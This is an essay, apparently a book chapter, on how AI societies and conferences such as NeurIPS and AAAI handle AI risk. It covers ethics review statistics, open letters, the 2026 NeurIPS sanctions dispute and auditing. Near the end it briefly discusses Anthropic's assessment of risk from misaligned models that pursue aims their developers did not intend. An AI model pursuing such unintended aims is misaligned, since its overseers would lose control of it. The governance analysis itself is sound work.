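The panel's main legacy was outside AAAI. Horvitz wanted a much longer study, and in 2014 he persuaded Stanford University to host one that would last a hundred years, with a new panel reporting every five years. In *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014), he included loss of control among the topics and argued that researchers should address people's anxieties even if they were unwarranted.

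About five years after the panel, Selman recalled in his talk *Intelligence Explosion* that its members had found outsiders' warnings too alarmist. He said a good fraction of AI researchers had since changed their minds, mainly because machine perception was starting to work. The panel's reassurance was reasonable in 2009, but it depended on slow progress, and the chairs had not said what would make them reconsider.

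### The NeurIPS experiment

In 2020 NeurIPS required every paper to include a statement of its "broader impact", covering good and bad consequences for society. The statement did not count towards the page limit. Researchers whose work was very theoretical could write that the requirement did not apply to them.

The organisers said they would not reject a paper solely because of its broader impact statement, but might reject one on ethical grounds. These rules are compatible, since a harmless paper can have a poor statement, but authors were understandably confused. In *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) thought the rules conflicted.

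A separate ethics review dealt with the papers themselves. Any technical reviewer could flag a paper, for example because it created an undue risk of harm or misused personal data. If the paper also had strong technical reviews, it went to a pool of 22 ethics reviewers. Just 13 of more than 9,400 submissions got that far. According to *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021), the organisers rejected four of them and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised the impact statement or removed problematic data.

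*The Ethics Board* (2021), a post on a computer science blog, accepted that the four rejections might have been legitimate, but warned that there was a fine line between enforcing professional ethics and rejecting a paper because its question or result was unwelcome. Outsiders could not tell which had happened because they had not seen the criteria.

### What the authors wrote

*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) analysed the statements in all 1,898 accepted papers. Their average length was 169 words, about one paragraph. In about 10 per cent of the papers, the statement was effectively an opt-out, sometimes just "Not applicable". Opt-outs were much more common in theory papers (25 per cent) than in applications papers (2 per cent). The longest statement, at 4,337 words, was in the paper that introduced OpenAI's language model GPT-3.

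Authors seemed more comfortable discussing benefits. The average statement used synonyms of "positive" 4.6 times and synonyms of "negative" 3.6 times. Counting words is a crude test, but Nanayakkara and colleagues read 300 of the statements and also found some that listed only benefits and others that added a short caveat about misuse at the end.

The most common impacts in the statements were efficiency (30 per cent of statements), bias and fairness (24 per cent), robustness and reliability (21 per cent) and privacy (19 per cent). Losing control of advanced systems was not one of the study's categories, which is unsurprising because most of the papers dealt with narrow technical problems. The requirement therefore probably produced little discussion of this risk, which would divide the field in 2023.

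It was the first year of the requirement, and authors had few examples to follow. Some thought hard about their work, while others treated the statement as a chore. In a small survey of 50 researchers that Nanayakkara and colleagues cite, respondents described the statement as a burden, although most had spent less than two hours on it.

### Why a checklist replaced the statements

The next year's programme chairs dropped the compulsory statement. In *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2021), they explained that authors wanted more guidance on responsible research and more freedom in how they discussed it. The new checklist covered reproducibility, limitations and research ethics as well as harm to society. Authors used it to state whether they had discussed potential negative impacts, and they could answer no without risking rejection for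 it.

The checklist's one clear advantage was that authors could not answer a question about harm by listing benefits. But ticking a box takes less thought than writing a paragraph. Any discussion of harm now also counted toward the page limit, so it competed with the technical results for space. The chairs tried to compensate by raising the limit from eight pages to nine.

The organisers also expanded the ethics review. In 2021 they sent every flagged paper to ethics reviewers, even those with little chance of acceptance, because they wanted to educate authors as well as screen papers.

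| Year | Submissions | Papers flagged | Reported outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 9,467 | 13 sent to ethics reviewers | 4 rejected, 7 accepted with conditions |
| 2021 | 9,122 | 265 (2.9%) | 1 rejected, 8 accepted with conditions |
| 2022 | 10,858 | 474 (4.4%) | Rejection or conditions recommended for 4 dataset papers |
| 2023 | 13,321 | 502 (3.8%) | Not reported |

The totals for 2022 and 2023 come from NeurIPS (2023) and include a separate track for datasets and benchmarks. *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022), an earlier account by the organisers, gives slightly higher numbers of flagged papers for 2022.

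Whether a paper submitted to NeurIPS in 2021 received an ethics review depended heavily on who read it. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) reports that in 97 per cent of the papers flagged for ethical concerns, only one reviewer had raised the issue. The organisers also sent 882 papers to two independent committees. One committee's reviewers flagged 23 of these and the other's flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. Late in the process, the organisers had to search for terms connected with surveillance and biometric data to find papers that reviewers had missed.

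Reviewers may flag more papers for ethical concerns when their instructions are clearer. At NAACL 2021, a computational linguistics conference, reviewers received a list of ethics questions and referred 8 per cent of main-track papers to an ethics committee. But more flags are not necessarily better. At NeurIPS in 2022, the ethics chairs found no apparent ethical problem in 103 of the 419 main-track papers that reviewers had flagged.

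### The rules in 2026

Authors submitting to the 2026 NeurIPS conference still had to complete a checklist, but not a separate section on broader impacts. They also had to follow the code of ethics that NeurIPS adopted in 2023. In its handbook for authors and reviewers, NeurIPS (2026) says it will not accept "research whose primary goal is to increase the lethality of weapons systems". This is firmer than anything AAAI or the ACM is known to have adopted on weapons. However, few authors would describe their main goal that way, and a paper on recognising objects from a drone could easily be accepted.

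The code also tells authors to consider whether people could use their technology to injure or kill, and to use safeguards when releasing models with a high risk of misuse. It does not specifically mention losing control of an AI system, though a reviewer could raise this under the general heading of safety. The organisers can reject a paper that breaks the code, withdraw it after publication, or inform the authors' employers.

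AI societies seem reluctant to use these powers. When NeurIPS (2026) recruited ethics reviewers in May, it told them that the process was not "disciplinary or punitive" and that rejections on ethical grounds were rare. Ethics reviewers can only advise, and the programme chairs make the final decision.

The number of papers makes close scrutiny difficult. NeurIPS received 21,575 submissions in 2025, according to its *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025), more than double the number in 2020. If reviewers flagged papers at the main track's 2023 rate, about 700 would need an ethics review.

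### Do authors change their research?

The best evidence comes from a similar conference, ICLR, which publishes the reviews of rejected papers as well as accepted ones. In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) found that the number of ICLR papers with ethics flags rose from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026. They also found 446 flagged papers that were rejected or withdrawn from ICLR and later appeared elsewhere, and compared the old and new versions.

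In 217 cases, the authors made no visible change related to the concern. In another 153, they mainly changed the wording, for instance by adding a discussion of harms. They changed the methods or procedures in only 76 papers (17 per cent), for example by adding new safety tests, obtaining consent from participants or restricting access to data. Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions after the paper was rejected.

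These results are discouraging, but the 83 per cent figure may overstate how many authors ignored a real danger. Many flags at NeurIPS were mistaken, and if the same is true at ICLR, some authors were right to change nothing. The study would also have missed anyone who abandoned a project because of a flag. On the other hand, some of the 76 may have changed their methods for unrelated reasons. Nishi and colleagues suggest requiring authors to disclose earlier flags in confidence when they resubmit a paper, and starting ethics review before they have collected their data. Earlier review would probably prevent more harm than disclosure, because a review at submission, like the microbiologists' screening of manuscripts, usually comes after the experiment is over.

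Checklists have produced a lot of careless answers. In *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, Jinnath and Zhao (2026) studied a checklist partly based on the NeurIPS one, using 3,214 papers from EMNLP 2025, a large conference on language technology. In the main track, 53 per cent of authors dismissed the potential risks or social impacts of their work. When authors answered "no" to a question and had to explain why, 45 per cent of the explanations were inadequate, and some were blank. A few of the authors who saw no risk may have been right, but reviewers cannot tell when the explanation is blank.

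The NeurIPS process may have had more influence by prompting internal ethics reviews elsewhere than by rejecting a handful of papers, because an internal review can start before the research does. Luccioni and colleagues wrote that Microsoft, DeepMind and Stanford had cited the process as an impetus for their own reviews. But Luccioni and colleagues ran the process themselves, and they did not report whether those reviews had stopped any projects.

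### The presidents' letter and its rivals

In 2023 the debate moved from individual papers to whether companies should build more powerful systems. In an open letter published on 22 March, the Future of Life Institute asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. Many AI researchers signed the letter, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

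Two weeks later, nineteen of AAAI's current, former and incoming presidents published their own letter. Seven of them had served on the 2008–09 panel. They acknowledged that AI could make errors, give biased advice, threaten privacy, help criminals and affect jobs, but they did not mention a pause or the loss of human control. They wanted governments to fund university research on large models and to "insightfully regulate applications". They also asked companies to share safety information and give university researchers access to their models.

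The presidents also encouraged AAAI to do more on safety, but they stated that the views were their own, so the letter was not a statement by the society, although a casual reader could easily have mistaken it for one. The letter was also relatively safe, because its proposals would have given money and access to university researchers, who make up much of the field, and would not have required anyone to stop an experiment. As the American mathematicians found in 1988, scientists agree much more readily on research funding than on which projects to refuse.

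In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement was easier to sign than the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems, because it did not commit signatories to a particular policy.

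In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a more demanding statement. Its signatories, again including Hinton and Bengio, called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities, until there was strong public support for developing it and broad scientific consensus that this could be done safely. A scientific society would be an obvious body to judge whether such a consensus existed, but no large AI society is known to have endorsed the statement or offered to make that judgment.

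The ACM took an official position that fell between the presidents' letter and the pause letter. In June 2023 its Technology Policy Council issued principles for generative AI. The council called for limits on the technology's use where necessary to prevent harm, human oversight of high-risk systems, and ways to audit systems and correct their errors. These principles mainly concerned products in use, so they did little to restrict research on more powerful models.

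### How much do AI researchers disagree?

A society that took a stand on advanced AI would have to choose between sharply opposed views. Hinton, Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on neural networks. Hinton and Bengio have warned that AI could cause human extinction, while LeCun has dismissed the idea.

Less famous researchers are divided too. In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. The median answer was a 5 per cent chance that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents put the chance at 10 per cent or more.

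In March 2025 AAAI published a report on the future of AI research by a new presidential panel led by Francesca Rossi of IBM. The report covered 17 topics, including reasoning, hardware, and ethics and safety, and drew on a survey of 475 people in the field, about two-thirds of them from universities. Of those who answered, 76 per cent thought it unlikely that scaling up existing methods would produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. Seventy per cent opposed halting research aimed at AGI until full safety and control mechanisms existed. Yet 77 per cent thought designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits should come before pursuing AGI directly, and 82 per cent thought any AGI built by a private company should be publicly owned.

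The survey was small, and people chose whether to take part, so its results can't be treated as a vote of AAAI's members. AI has also advanced a great deal since then, and some respondents may have changed their minds, as Selman's colleagues did after 2009. The question about a halt was unusually strict, because someone could oppose waiting for *full* safety mechanisms and still support a six-month pause. Still, endorsing the pause letter would probably have alienated a large share of AAAI's members.

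AAAI also could not easily have avoided the disagreement by commissioning a technical study. The physicists who studied missile defence could compare a laser's power with the power needed to destroy a missile, but AI researchers have no agreed figure for how capable a system must be before people could lose control of it.

When researchers disagree about the size of the risk, a society has good reason not to announce that extinction is likely or unlikely, but less reason to say nothing about precautions. A researcher who puts the risk at 10 per cent and one who puts it at 0.1 per cent might both want companies to test a powerful model before releasing it. Answers about risks and benefits in AAAI's survey suggest that a stand on safeguards could have won much wider support than a stand on a pause.

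### A new association for AI safety

Russell, who had long wanted the existing societies to take positions, became the provisional first president of a new body, the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. The association is a non-profit that individuals can join, and its stated aim is that AI systems be guaranteed to operate safely and ethically. It held its first conference in Paris in February 2025, just before governments met there for a summit on AI, and published a call to action addressed to lawmakers, academics and the public. It held a second conference in February 2026 at UNESCO's headquarters in Paris.

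The word "guaranteed" alone makes this a strong position. Engineers cannot give such a guarantee for today's most capable models, so a government that took the aim literally might have to keep those models off the market. AAAI would have trouble adopting the aim because many of its members build or study them.

Like the physicists' breakaway group of 1969, the association can speak without first persuading its opponents, here LeCun and those who agree with him. But a government can reply that it does not represent the whole field. The association also has no control over the large conferences where researchers build their careers, so unlike NeurIPS, it cannot require authors to answer questions about risk.

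## How much leverage do AI societies have over the companies that build AI?

NeurIPS can make authors answer questions about risk because researchers want to publish there, but companies building the most advanced systems need its approval less than they once did. In 2017 Google researchers published the Transformer, the design behind most large language models, at NeurIPS, as noted in Caixin's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026). When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it published its own technical report and withheld the model's size, training data and the computing power used, citing competition and safety. Companies produced nearly 90 per cent of notable models in 2024, according to Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025*.

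A conference can set conditions only on the papers it receives. If NeurIPS refused work from a company with poor safety practices, the company could post its results on its own website or keep them secret. The refusal would mostly hurt the company's junior researchers and their university co-authors, who need publications to get their next job.

### What companies want from conferences

Companies go to conferences largely to hire. NeurIPS has advertised its meeting to exhibitors as "an extraordinary recruiting opportunity". The top tier of exhibitors listed by NeurIPS (2025) included Google, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft, ByteDance and Ant Group, along with at least seven trading and investment firms. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was in the top two tiers, so NeurIPS could not have put much pressure on them by threatening to refuse their money.

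AI societies also depend on the companies. Google, Apple, Baidu and Tencent are among the sponsors of EMNLP, a language-technology conference that "could not take place" without its sponsors, according to EMNLP's *Sponsors* (2026). Companies also supply many of the volunteers. The three ethics review chairs for the 2026 NeurIPS conference came from Microsoft Research, Princeton University and Intel Labs, according to NeurIPS's *The Fortieth Annual Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems* (2026). This doesn't prove that sponsors influence safety rules, but organisers who excluded a large company would have to replace its money and some of their fellow organisers.

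Prestige is hard to use as leverage. The China Computer Federation (CCF), China's main society for computer scientists, ranks conferences, and Chinese universities often use the rankings to judge researchers. The CCF downgraded IJCAI, yet Chinese researchers still submitted more papers there in 2026 than researchers from any other country, apparently because they made their own judgment of what an IJCAI paper was worth. Visa problems did more than the downgrade to keep them from attending the meeting, according to Leiphone's *IJCAI 2026 复盘局* (2026).

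Credentials give AI societies almost no leverage. Hospitals require a certificate from the anesthesiologists' board, so the board could threaten to revoke it from doctors who took part in executions. AI companies hire people without a licence, a society membership or, in some cases, a degree. The ACM gives the Turing Award and several societies elect fellows, but withholding these honours for reckless work would affect only the few people likely to receive them.

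AI societies have many expert members, but those who know most about the newest models work for the companies that build them and have signed confidentiality agreements. An outside panel would need the companies' permission to examine those models, much as the physicists who studied the Star Wars missile defense program needed the Pentagon's.

Convening researchers is more promising, because few other places bring together people from rival companies and countries. *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that more elite AI researchers now work in China than in the United States. A safety norm agreed without the researchers in China would leave out a large part of the field. In March 2026, NeurIPS nearly lost many of them because of a web link.

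### Five days in March

On 23 March, NeurIPS published its handbook for authors. In it, the foundation said that US law prohibited it from providing "services", including peer review and publishing, to people representing sanctioned institutions, and that it therefore could not accept their papers. The handbook linked to a search tool run by the US Treasury.

The tool covered several lists with very different legal effects. People and organisations on the Specially Designated Nationals (SDN) list have their assets frozen, and Americans may not do business with them. Another list names companies that the US government connects with the Chinese military, such as Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC, but only stops Americans from trading their securities. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* (2026), an unsigned online analysis, explains that the link made both lists look like grounds for rejection.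 Huawei had sponsored the conference.

On Wednesday the CCF called on all Chinese computer scientists to stop reviewing for NeurIPS and submitting papers to it. It also threatened to remove NeurIPS from its list of recommended conferences unless the organisers promptly corrected the rule, according to a Guangming Daily report on the Global Times website.

The China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), a federation of the country's scientific societies, accused NeurIPS of bringing "political hegemony into academic exchanges" (Tang, 2026, *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization*). Two Tencent researchers had declined senior roles at the conference. The protest extended beyond China. Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore with no connection to any listed institution, said she would not review papers that year. Others suggested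 moving the NeurIPS foundation out of the United States (The Transmitter, 2026, *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology*).

On 27 March, the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST) announced in its *Statement* (2026) that it would no longer pay for scholars to attend NeurIPS 2026. It also said that researchers applying for its project funding could not cite papers from that conference among their main achievements, though it would still recognise the papers' academic influence if a Chinese national society had evaluated them.

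Soon afterwards, NeurIPS apologised and reversed the policy, according to Eduardo Baptista of Reuters. It blamed a miscommunication between the foundation and its lawyers. Under the corrected rule, *Institutional Eligibility*, the foundation rejects papers only from those on the SDN list and people it reasonably believes represent or are affiliated with them. The rule still affects China, because the list includes about 873 Chinese entities by Tang's count.

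### Were the Chinese measures lifted?

CAST had not withdrawn its measures by 19 April 2026, when The Wire China published *The AI Science Separation*, and it does not seem to have announced a withdrawal since. It may never need to withdraw them, because they apply only to the 2026 conference, which opens in Sydney on 6 December.

The CCF had made a conditional threat and probably did not carry it out. A list of CCF-recommended conferences on a Shanghai Jiao Tong University website still had NeurIPS in the top rank in June, though the site's owner may not have updated the list.

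Some researchers did stay away. A Chinese scientist who had helped run the review process told The Wire China that many colleagues would not submit papers because they feared it would look "politically incorrect" and damage their careers. But in the autumn the organising committee still included people from Peking University and Ant Group. Without a count of Chinese submissions, it is hard to say whether staying away or taking part was more common.

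### Why NeurIPS gave way

The boycott probably made NeurIPS act faster, but the organisers had other reasons to back down. Their rule went beyond both what the law required and their own past practice, so embarrassment was the only downside to correcting it. Researchers outside China were complaining too. CAST's announcement came shortly before the apology, which NeurIPS may already have been preparing.

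Still, the Chinese societies could threaten NeurIPS's supply of reviewers and papers, which it badly needed. Its 2025 conference used more than 20,000 reviewers and 1,600 area chairs, who oversee the reviewers, nearly all of them volunteers. Estimates of China's share of the papers vary widely. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* puts mainland institutions at 12 to 15 per cent of accepted papers, while an analysis cited by The Wire China found that China had overtaken the United States in 2025. By either estimate, a full boycott would have done serious damage.

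CAST also had more power over its researchers than a Western society usually has, because it pays for travel and projects. AAAI could ask its members to skip a conference, but it could do little to the career of someone who went.

The researchers who threatened to boycott KAIST in 2018 asked for something the university could easily give, and the university relied on researchers' goodwill. A safety boycott of an AI company would usually have less leverage, because the company would have to delay a valuable product and could carry on without volunteer reviewers or visiting professors.

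The dispute was about who could submit papers, not safety, but it suggests how people might receive a safety rule. If NeurIPS excluded companies that lacked an adequate safety policy, and most of those companies were Chinese, many Chinese researchers would suspect that Americans had designed the rule to help their own companies. The foundation's board, which had no members from mainland Chinese institutions in 2025, would struggle to convince them otherwise.

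National law limits what a worldwide conference can promise. NeurIPS could drop its mistaken rule, but it could not drop the SDN restriction unless the US government changed its position, as it has done before. In 2004 the Treasury reversed a ruling that would have required journals to get permission to edit papers from embargoed countries. In 2019 the Commerce Department clarified that its export rules did not cover peer review, which settled a dispute over Huawei employees reviewing papers for the IEEE, an engineering society. No court has decided whether peer review is a prohibited "service" under the Treasury's rules, so NeurIPS's lawyers could become more cautious again.

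The dispute has also weakened NeurIPS as a meeting place. Chinese scientific bodies responded by asking the organisers of domestic conferences how their events could compete better. Joint AI papers by Chinese and American researchers had already peaked in 2019, according to research by Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney. If the two communities end up at separate conferences, each will find it harder to persuade the other to follow a safety norm.

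### Employees have had more success

In April 2018 The New York Times reported that more than 3,100 Google employees had signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. About a dozen people resigned. In June Google told its staff it would not renew the contract and published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons.

No AI society has changed a large company's behaviour so quickly. Google needed these employees and would have struggled to replace them, since rivals were competing for the same people. The contract was also small by Google's standards. Academics supported the protest in an open letter, but the threat of losing staff probably mattered more.

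The protest did not stop Maven. Palantir and other companies took over the work, much as the Pentagon had substituted psychologists for psychiatrists. Employees can change a company's policy while it needs them, but they can't easily make the change last. Google later became less tolerant of protest. In 2024 it dismissed about 50 workers after sit-ins over a cloud-computing contract with the Israeli government, and in February 2025 it dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons.

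By 2026 Maven was reportedly running Claude, Anthropic's AI model (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, 2026). By then Anthropic was in its own dispute with the Pentagon.

### When the company itself refuses

Anthropic asked for assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a supplier out of defence work.

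Anthropic challenged the Pentagon's supply chain risk designation in court. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. But on 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

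Anthropic could withhold a product that the military was already using, which is far more than any society can do. Even so, it had not obtained the assurances it asked for, and it was facing serious consequences for asking, as other companies will have noticed. The government's argument had some basis, since an army has good reason to worry about a supplier who can change a system after delivery. But the same argument could apply to any developer that builds safety limits into a model and keeps control of its updates.

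No large AI society is known to have taken a position on the dispute. A society with members on both sides would understandably avoid saying whether the Pentagon should have accepted Anthropic's terms. But the judges also had to consider how far a developer can influence a model that a customer is already using. A panel of AI researchers could have explained that technical question to the court without endorsing either side.

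### Who sets the rules now

The companies write most of the detailed safety rules themselves. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), for example, OpenAI said it requires one review before a model moves from research to use by staff and another before release.

Outside assessors check some of this work. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six people from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI reached agreements with METR and three other assessors, under which it can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

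Several American states have passed laws covering the largest developers. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) summarise these laws. The companies also made voluntary commitments to the White House in an accord signed on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported the deadlines for meeting them in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

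| Source of the rules | Main demands on developers | Who can act on a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Company frameworks | Tests and safeguards the company chooses | The company |
| Outside assessors | Access to models, staff or documents, as agreed | The assessor, by publishing criticism |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | A published safety framework, whistleblower protection, incident reports within 15 days | The state |
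| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours | The state, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Independent audits every year from 2028 | The state |
| White House accord | Internal safety teams and outside auditors by 31 December 2026 | Nobody directly, because it is voluntary |

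Scientific societies do not seem to have a formal role in any of these arrangements. Their members wrote much of the research on which the arrangements are based, and some of the assessors publish at NeurIPS, but a company does not need AAAI's permission to release a model.

### Do researchers trust societies?

The best-known evidence on this dates from 2019, when Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 people who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. Their paper, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), reports that respondents placed high trust in scientific and international organisations to shape AI in the public interest, moderate trust in most Western technology companies, and little trust in national militaries, Chinese technology companies or Facebook. Most also wanted machine-learning institutions to review research for possible harms before publication.

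When the survey was done, few people outside the field had used a large language model, and OpenAI had about a hundred employees. Many researchers have since joined the companies the survey covered, but no recent survey seems to have measured whether they now trust METR more than AAAI. The finding also predated compulsory impact statements at NeurIPS, which many researchers treated as a chore, though they may still have trusted the institution in general.

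### What societies could still do

AI societies have their clearest opportunity for influence in auditing. Under the White House accord, companies must hire outside auditors by the end of December 2026, but the minimum standards for the internal controls those auditors might examine are not due until 31 January 2027. Someone will have to decide what an auditor needs to know, how much evidence is enough, and whether a firm can audit a company that also pays it for other work. The IEEE already writes technical standards, and a society could write one for AI auditors even if its members disagreed about the risk of extinction from AI.

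For decades the American accountants' professional body wrote the standards for auditing companies listed on the stock market, which is an encouraging precedent for AI societies. But after the frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress gave the job to a new board in 2002 because it no longer trusted the profession to police itself. AI societies would face the same suspicion from the start, since many of their members work for the companies that AI auditors would inspect.

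Societies could also convene panels on disputed safety claims. In 2026, Anthropic judged that there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but it called the company's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". A government official reading both documents might want a third opinion from people neither organisation had chosen. The panel would need confidential evidence, which a company could refuse to supply if it disliked the panel's early questions. The panel would also have to work much faster than the American Physical Society, whose Star Wars study took more than three years, or the models would be obsolete before it reported.

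Supporting whistleblowers would need less cooperation from companies. California's law protects some employees who report dangers, but a researcher deciding whether to speak may still need a lawyer, advice from someone who understands the technology, and a new job. The IEEE, an engineering society, has supported whistleblowers before. In 1972 San Francisco's new rail system, BART, dismissed three engineers who had warned that its automatic train control was unsafe. That October a train ran off the end of the track at Fremont because of a fault in the control equipment. When the engineers sued, the IEEE filed a brief arguing that an engineer's contract includes a duty to protect the public. The case settled before the court ruled on that argument, and the IEEE's Society on Social Implications of Technology later gave the three men an award.
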